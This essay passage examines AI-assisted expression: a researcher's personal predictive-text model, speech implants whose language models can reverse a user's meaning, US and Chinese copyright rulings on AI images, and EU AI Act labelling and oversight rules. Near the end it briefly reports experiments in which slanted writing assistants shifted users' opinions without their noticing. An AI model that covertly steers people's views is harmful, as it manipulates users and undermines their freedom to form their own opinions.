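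People can also fail to express themselves when they use their own words but take too long. An earlier study by Weinberg and others, *Why So Serious?* (2024), explored AI tools that help people who speak by typing to make jokes in time, since a joke that comes two minutes late is usually no longer funny. Some users were willing to give up some authorship for speed. Others worried about authenticity and about AI changing how they saw themselves.

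### Three months with a personal model

Weinberg has typed to communicate for over a decade, usually on his phone, and shows people the screen. For *I, Robot?*, he recorded his side of face-to-face conversations for seven months, a total of 19,764 messages. He and his colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1-mini on most of these messages, and he then used its suggestions in daily life for three months.

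He accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, about 2%, and most often took a single word. Messages with accepted suggestions averaged 41.7 words a minute, compared with 31.4 for those without, but speeds varied enormously and he chose when to accept, so the model may not have caused the whole difference. The model was most useful when he explained his research. He described the research to a Venezuelan acquaintance in a mixture of Spanish and English, typing 8 of the 25 words himself. When he was in a hurry at an airport, he rejected all 130 suggestions.

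The model reflected only part of him. He had sworn less and avoided some jokes while the app was recording. He then kept swearing and dark humour out of the training data because he did not trust the model to use them appropriately. Over time, he noticed that it steered conversations towards familiar topics and vocabulary. People often read his screen as he typed and sometimes mistook a suggestion for his own words before he had accepted it. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

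This is one researcher's account of a system he helped design, and he types much faster than most people who rely on such aids. He lost almost nothing by ignoring a bad suggestion. Someone like Nadia might accept far more suggestions and have more reason to wonder afterwards whose idea a sentence was.

### From brain activity to words

A speech implant lets people produce words without using their hands or eyes. Surgeons place small arrays of electrodes in the part of the brain that controls the mouth and throat, and the user tries to speak. In the system that Card and colleagues tested, a neural network estimates the probability of each of the 39 English speech sounds every 80 milliseconds. A language model then searches for the most likely sequence of words from a 125,000-word vocabulary, and a larger model compares the best candidates once the user has finished.

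These systems have improved quickly. According to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, an earlier implant got 23.8% of words wrong with a vocabulary of this size. The implant in Card's study eventually got less than 1% wrong when the man using it read sentences aloud from a screen. He used it at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, mostly without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with the 6.3 words a minute he had previously typed.

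Conversation was harder than reading from a screen. He rated 53.3% of his sentences as completely correct from the start and corrected another 12.9% using his gaze or a cursor. Of the sentences he left uncorrected, 26.1% of the total were mostly correct and about 8% were not. He often strung several sentences together, and these longer entries had more chances to contain an error. He came to prefer moving his face without making a sound, which was faster and less tiring but gave 96.5% word accuracy in tests. If errors occur at random, at that rate about a third of 11-word sentences would still contain at least one.

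### When the likeliest sentence is wrong

Suppose Nadia gets an implant and tries to say "I can forgive him". "Can" and "can't" sound much alike, so the signals do not settle which she means. In simplified form, the decoder ranks sentences by this rule:

P(sentence | signals) ∝ P(signals | sentence) × P(sentence)

The first factor on the right is how well the sentence fits her brain activity, and the second is how likely the sentence was before she tried to speak. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

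| Candidate | Fit with the signals | Likelihood beforehand | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I can forgive him | 3 | 1 | 3 | 23% |
| I can't forgive him | 1 | 10 | 10 | 77% |

Nadia's brain activity fits the sentence she intends three times as well as it fits "I can't forgive him", but people say "I can't forgive him" ten times as often, so the decoder displays that. This is a sensible choice for a decoder that picks the more probable sentence, and it would be right in about 77 of 100 cases like this one. Here it is wrong, and the error reverses Nadia's meaning.

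Training the model on her past conversations could make the problem worse. If she has said for ten years that she can't forgive her brother, the model will assign "can't" an even higher probability before she says anything, and it is most likely to misstate her meaning on the day she changes her mind.

Her brother would also have no reason to suspect a mistake. The sentences that Card's participant rated as mostly correct include "very decision because you will see so many jokes" and "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". A listener would probably question the first. The second is odd but grammatical, and someone who knew the man liked to joke might well believe it.

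### Whether to speak, what to say and when to stop

In *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, Maslen and Rainey (2020) developed questions about accuracy and control that they had raised with colleagues the year before. They distinguish technical accuracy, or how faithfully the device records and converts brain signals, from semantic accuracy, or whether the output is what the user wanted to say. Nadia's device may have been technically accurate even if its output wasn't what she wanted to say.

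Semantic accuracy is hard to measure because speakers often begin with what Maslen and Rainey call "hazy intentions". A speaker may know she wants to disagree before she knows which words she will use. By contrast, a person who steers a wheelchair with brain signals usually knows where she wants to go and may not care about the route. Maslen and Rainey conclude that users of speech implants need more control over the process itself, even if this makes the device less efficient. They discuss three things a user should be able to control.

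Users must first be able to decide whether to say anything. This is now a practical problem because implants can pick up some words that people only imagine saying. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) had three people with severely impaired speech imagine saying sentences. The system got 14% to 33% of the words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words, and 26% to 54% wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, which two of the participants tried. Imagining speech was less tiring than attempting it. But when two participants silently counted coloured shapes, without being told to use words, the system could pick out rising numbers. Its output during freer thought was mostly gibberish.

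Kunz and colleagues tested a system that produced no output unless the user first imagined saying a password, "chittychittybangbang", which few people would think by accident. One participant, a 68-year-old woman with ALS, imagined 40 sentences with the password and the same 40 without it, and the system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials. For implants that decode attempted speech, the team trained a decoder to treat imagined sentences as silence, which worked well on recorded data.

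The password is a good way for a user to control whether the system speaks for her, at least if she can keep her mind on one sentence. The test did not show what would happen if her attention wandered after she unlocked the system. A password also cannot stop the language model from replacing "can" with "can't".

The second kind of control is the ability to shape speech as it comes out. Maslen and Rainey call this "guidance control", although they mean something narrower than Fischer and Ravizza did. In *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025), Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues describe an implant that provides much more of it. The implant turned signals from 256 electrodes directly into a voice for a man with ALS, who could hear himself and adjust as he spoke. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* puts the delay at under 10 milliseconds. He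 sang short melodies and could stress any word in "I never said she stole my money", which changes what the sentence implies. A researcher on the project told UC Davis that decoding into text is like text messaging, while this is more like a voice call.

The system could also produce made-up words and sounds such as "hmm", so it was not confined to likely sequences of dictionary words. That makes it less likely that a fluent correction will replace what the user meant. But everyone in the room hears a mistake as soon as the speaker does.

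Finally, users need a veto. Maslen and Rainey thought that someone who texts with predictive software has far more control than the user of a speech implant, because the texter sees a draft and has to press "send". They expected continuous speech to have no such draft and wanted users at least to be able to stop it midway. Card's system shows the words on a screen and reads them aloud only if the user asks. Yet its user corrected little more than a quarter of the sentences that came out wrong, though he had no correction screen for the first few months. When a veto takes effort, users mainly use it for the sentences they care about most.

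The two implants thus provide different kinds of control, and researchers disagree about which matters more for expression. *The ethics of speech ownership in the context of neural control* suggests that accuracy may matter most for practical messages, such as requests for care, while speed and fluency may matter most for opinions and emotions. Putting speed first suits a joke but seems wrong for Nadia's remark about her brother, where she would surely accept a delay to get one word right. *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* argues that prospective users should help decide how much autocorrection to use. Letting them change the setting from one conversation to the next would be better still.

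### Whose words they are

Maslen and Rainey propose that synthetic speech belongs to the user if she would endorse it on reflection, knowing that the device may have shaped it. To endorse it, she must find that it fits her character or be able to give other reasons for accepting it. They add that having said and endorsed similar things before could be enough. That is probably true of a habitual greeting, but "I can't forgive him" is consistent with ten years of Nadia's conversation and still is not what she means now.

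They also distinguish owning the words from being responsible for producing them. Nadia knows that her implant makes mistakes, so if her brother hears the wrong sentence, she should correct it, but she doesn't deserve his resentment for a thought she didn't have.

These cases count against Robbins and Blundell's claim that people who communicate through AI-produced words are replacing communication with something else. Nadia's typing aid completed three words from their first letters, but "I can forgive him" is as much her own as if she had typed every letter. With the implant, she tries to say the words first and the software then improves the result, which is the order Robbins and Blundell prefer, yet it can still put the opposite of her view on the screen. Whether a sentence is hers depends on whether it would have been different if she had meant something else, and on whether she knows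 what it says.

Cases are harder when the user had not decided what to say. While describing a study to someone, Weinberg accepted an ending he had not planned, "and later analyzed the themes in the responses". He knew what it said, believed it and could have left it out with one more keystroke, which seems enough to make the statement his. If replacing it had taken him two minutes, his acceptance would be much weaker evidence that the statement was his.

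## Legal tests of human control over texts and images

Weinberg could decide for himself whether the ending he accepted was his own, but courts and regulators have to decide such questions about strangers, often with little more than a form and the finished work. In the United States, copyright in an AI output depends on whether a person controlled its expressive details. In the European Union, publishers can leave the AI label off certain texts if someone has reviewed them and someone takes responsibility for them. Both rules require officials to decide how much human control is enough, though lawmakers designed neither as a test of self-expression.

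### Prompts as instructions

Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words, shapes or sounds of a work, but not the ideas behind it. Anyone may paint a cat in a robe, but they may not copy someone else's painting of one.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) applies this distinction to generative AI. The Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, "prompts do not alone provide sufficient control" to make the user an author. In its view, a prompt conveys ideas, and the software determines how they are expressed. The Office tested this with a prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe. According to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the picture included things specified in the prompt, but the prompt had not specified the cat's breed, size, pose or facial expression, or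 the human hand that also appeared.

Linklaters' *Copyrightability of AI generated materials and US copyright law* quotes the US Copyright Office as calling the "time, expense, or effort" of revising prompts irrelevant, because copyright protects original authorship rather than hard work. Someone could therefore deserve credit for the hours they spent with an image generator and still own no copyright in the result.

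### What a user can still claim

The U.S. Copyright Office protects an AI output where a human "has determined sufficient expressive elements" (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). For example, if an artist gives the software their own drawing and it is still recognisable in the output, the artist has copyright in what remains of it. This is close to the tracking condition, applied to one element at a time, because if the artist had drawn a different face, the output would have shown a different face.

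A person can also arrange generated material or edit it creatively. In 2023 the Office registered the text and arrangement of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with pictures from the image generator Midjourney, but not the individual pictures.

Choosing and arranging many pictures can earn copyright, although choosing one does not, and counting bits helps explain why. Picking one picture out of 100 involves at most 6.6 bits of choice, while picking 20 of the 100 and putting them in order involves up to 130. The Office doesn't count bits, and a dull arrangement would fail however many it took, but the person who arranges the pictures has far more room to make their own choices.

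Using AI to assist a person's creativity, rather than replace it, does not affect copyright. One of the report's examples is a recording by Randy Travis, a country singer who lost much of his speech after a stroke and used AI to help recreate his voice. The Office registered the recording. Many users of the speech devices described earlier would be in a similar position, since they decide what to say and use software to say it.

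### The machine as author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, went further. According to Stanford's summary, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, he applied to register a picture with his software, the "Creativity Machine", as its sole author and himself as its owner. The appeal court held, in an opinion by Judge Patricia Millett (*Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 2025), that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The court relied on the wording of the statute. For example, copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow or children, which makes little sense for a machine.

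On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The lower court's ruling therefore stands, but the Supreme Court has not endorsed it.

The case settles little for most users, because they want to hold the copyright themselves rather than have their software hold it. Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules* notes that the court left open whether a person who made and used an AI can be the author of what it generates.

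### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen's lawsuit against the Office raises that question for an ordinary user. In 2022 he used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a state art competition. He says he entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney produced four pictures for each prompt, and he could ask for variations on any he liked. He then retouched his chosen picture in Photoshop and enlarged it.

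Allen's application named him as the sole author and did not mention AI, but the picture was already in the national news. He described his prompts in general terms and refused to hand them over, comparing disclosure to explaining a magic trick. The Office was willing to consider registering his own changes if he disclaimed the part Midjourney had generated. He declined, so the Office refused the application and he went to court. He requested judgment on 25 August 2025, according to Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. The case was still pending on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

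The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (January 2026) compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and turns down several attempts before accepting one, none of which would make the collector the painter. The Office also treats the 624 prompts as evidence against him, since someone who controlled the picture would not have had to keep trying. Midjourney's own guide warned users that if they asked for a party with "no cake", they would probably get a cake. One prompt for a pale green, owl-shaped pitcher produced twelve very different pitchers.

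The number of attempts is weaker evidence than the Office suggests. A poet who writes hundreds of drafts is still the author of the last one. But she can keep a good line and replace a bad one, whereas the Office says Allen had to accept each picture whole or try again. It adds that nothing in the record suggests his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th.

Even so, they may well have affected how Allen *wrote* the 624th. The Office's account also mentions the variations feature, which let him keep a picture's overall style and composition while changing the rest. In experiments by Vafa and colleagues, choosing among variations steered a picture better than rewriting the prompt did.

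Without the prompts, it is impossible to say how much Allen determined this way. If he had only picked the best of 2,496 pictures, four for each prompt, his choice would have determined at most 11.3 bits. His revisions and variations presumably determined more, but he has withheld the prompts, which are the best evidence of that. The Office also points out that he never claimed to have specified the number of people in the picture, the colours of their dresses or where the light comes from.

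### Cameras and thunderclaps

Allen's better argument is about photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had posed him, chosen the costume and arranged the light. A camera, like Midjourney, fills in many details that its user doesn't choose, so by Allen's argument those details shouldn't count against him.

The Office answers that photographers do not own those details either. In a later case, a court found that a photographer who took a picture of a father carrying his daughter had no claim to their pose, their clothes or the church behind them. The answer is consistent, though it is easy to feel some sympathy for Allen, who spent far longer on his picture than a tourist who gets some copyright in a snapshot framed in two seconds. But framing the snapshot fixes where everything in it goes, and a prompt seldom fixes anything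 so exactly.

Allen also argues that an artist can adopt a result he didn't plan. He relies on a 1951 case about engraved copies of old paintings, in which the court remarked that a copyist whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could "adopt" the accidental variation and copyright it. The U.S. Copyright Office replies that the slip was still the copyist's own, and that nobody becomes the author of someone else's expression by approving it. Allen concedes that picking out a shell on a beach may not make it yours.

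What Allen calls adoption is very close to endorsement, which can make a text self-expression but doesn't determine copyright. The lines of poetry that Daniel copied out for his aunt could express him, but that gave him no rights in them. A copywriter who detests a soap can still be the author of an advertisement that praises it. Copyright requires that the details of a work depend on its author's decisions, but the author doesn't have to mean what it says or even answer for it.

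The outcome of Allen's case may also be less useful to today's users than they hope. The court will review the decision the Office made on the evidence it had about an older system. The Office notes that image models released since early 2025 let people edit a picture step by step in plain English, and says the case does not concern those models. Someone who corrects the dress, then the lamp and then the faces has a much better claim to have controlled those details than Allen does. The Office also limited its 2025 conclusion about prompts to the technology of the time.

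### Li v. Liu and the need for records

The Beijing Internet Court had already taken the opposite view of prompting in *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023. Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman and posted it online. Liu used it without permission to illustrate an article. The court held that Li was the author because the picture reflected Li's aesthetic choices and personal judgment. Li had chosen the prompts and settings and kept adjusting them after seeing the first result. The court ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

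Repeated revision counted in Li's favour, but the US Copyright Office counts it against Allen. The two authorities disagree about how closely a person must determine a picture, more than about how image generators work. The Beijing court found it enough that Li's choices shaped the result, while the Copyright Office looks at which details a person's choices fixed.

Later Chinese rulings have been stricter about proof. A court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect generated pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs because the designer could not document how the pictures were made or reproduce them. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claim over a generated picture because the claimant had no original records of making it and offered only a later re-creation. Allen might lose in Beijing too, because he will not show his prompts.

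Asking for records seems sensible, because a finished picture rarely shows whether its maker adjusted it thirty times or took the first result. A log of prompts and rejected versions, like the one Loi proposes for philosophers, can show whether the picture changed when the maker wanted it to.

### When a published text needs a label

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required professional users of AI to tell readers when they have used it to generate or alter a text that informs the public on a matter of public interest. They do not have to do so if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and a human has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it.

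Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but kept that date. They postponed until 2 December a separate duty for AI providers to watermark generated content, according to Hogan Lovells' *The European Commission issues draft guidelines on the transparency requirements*.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) contain the most detailed reading of the exception. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission approved their content on 20 July but said they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages (European Commission, 2026).

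The Commission defines "human review" as "deliberate examination of the substance" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment, who must at least check the facts. Editorial control requires the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. A spelling check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system is not enough. If an editor signs off an article and then has a chatbot rewrite part of it, the exception no longer applies. The publisher must also make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

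This is a stricter test of understanding than the original tracing condition, because somebody must actually have examined the text, not just been in a position to understand it. The test is looser in another respect, because one person can review an article while a company takes responsibility for it. Understanding and responsibility may therefore lie with different people or organizations, as they did with the programmers and commanders of the autonomous weapon. The danger is smaller in publishing, because whoever holds editorial responsibility is also responsible for the review and has a good reason to make sure it happens.

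### Responsibility in place of expression

The labelling rule does not depend on whether a text reflects what anyone thinks. This is surely right for one of the Commission's examples, a public safety warning that an official approves before it goes out. People who read about a coming storm need the warning to be accurate and want someone to answer for it if it isn't, but they don't care whether the official chose the words.

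But the rule also covers texts that communicate opinions. Suppose a newspaper has a chatbot write a column about a new tax and prints it under a regular columnist's name. If an editor checks it properly and the newspaper takes responsibility, Article 50(4) does not require a label, even if the columnist has never thought about the tax. Readers can find out who is responsible for the column, but they cannot tell whether anyone holds the view it expresses. The newspaper's own standards may still forbid this.

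The exception still has some merit, because it gives publishers a strong incentive to review texts carefully. Readers tend to trust a writer less once they know the writer used AI, so publishers want to avoid the label. A rule that required a label even on reviewed texts would remove that incentive.

A deepfake, such as a realistic fake photograph, still needs the label however closely an editor has examined it, though the Act is more lenient about how to label evidently artistic or satirical works. Treating deepfakes more strictly than text makes sense because an editor who finds a false sentence can correct it, but can't make a fake scene real by reviewing it.

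The rule does not cover most of the texts people use to express themselves. It exempts personal, non-professional uses of AI and private correspondence, so it would not apply to anything Daniel sent his aunt. The European Commission also excludes fantasy novels and messages inside an organisation. A European university that sent its staff and students an email like Vanderbilt's would therefore probably not have to mention ChatGPT.

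The table applies the American and European rules to a few examples, wherever the people in them happen to live:

| Example | US copyright | EU label for text | Does it express the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel's heavily edited letter | In what he wrote himself | Not required | Yes |
| His one-line prompt, sent unread | None | Not required | Hardly |
| A chatbot's poem that a widow posts because it says what she feels | None | Not required | It can |
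| A chatbot's column on tax, reviewed by an editor | In any creative changes by humans | Not required | Only if the columnist holds the view |
| A chatbot's article on EU policy that nobody reviewed | None | Required | No |

### Oversight of high-risk systems

Article 14 of the AI Act, which does not apply yet, covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to rank job applicants. It requires providers to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its outputs, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. If a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or another bodily feature, at least two qualified people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

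The analyst who could not tell Eyal Weizman why an algorithm had flagged him lacked at least the ability to interpret its output. Under Article 14, that would have been a defect in the system as well as in the analyst's work. But Article 14 mainly requires that people be able to intervene, so a recruiter could have every ability it lists and still approve whatever ranking the software suggests. The exception for published texts requires that someone has actually examined the text.

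Article 14 corresponds most closely to the first part of the tracing condition, that somebody understands the system. It omits the second part, that this person knows others may hold them to account. The Act also requires employers and other users to choose overseers with suitable training and authority, but a competent overseer may still lack this knowledge.

### Freedom to form an opinion

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions as well as to express them, which neither copyright nor the labelling rule covers. The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, published draft guidance in June 2025 on what generative AI means for freedom of expression.

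In experiments, slanted writing assistants shifted people's opinions, mostly without their noticing, which suggests why the freedom to hold opinions matters here. A writer influenced this way could still own the copyright in every sentence she typed herself, and an editor could check her facts and take full responsibility for publishing the post. The post would then pass both the copyright and editorial responsibility tests, even though she might have argued the opposite with a different assistant.
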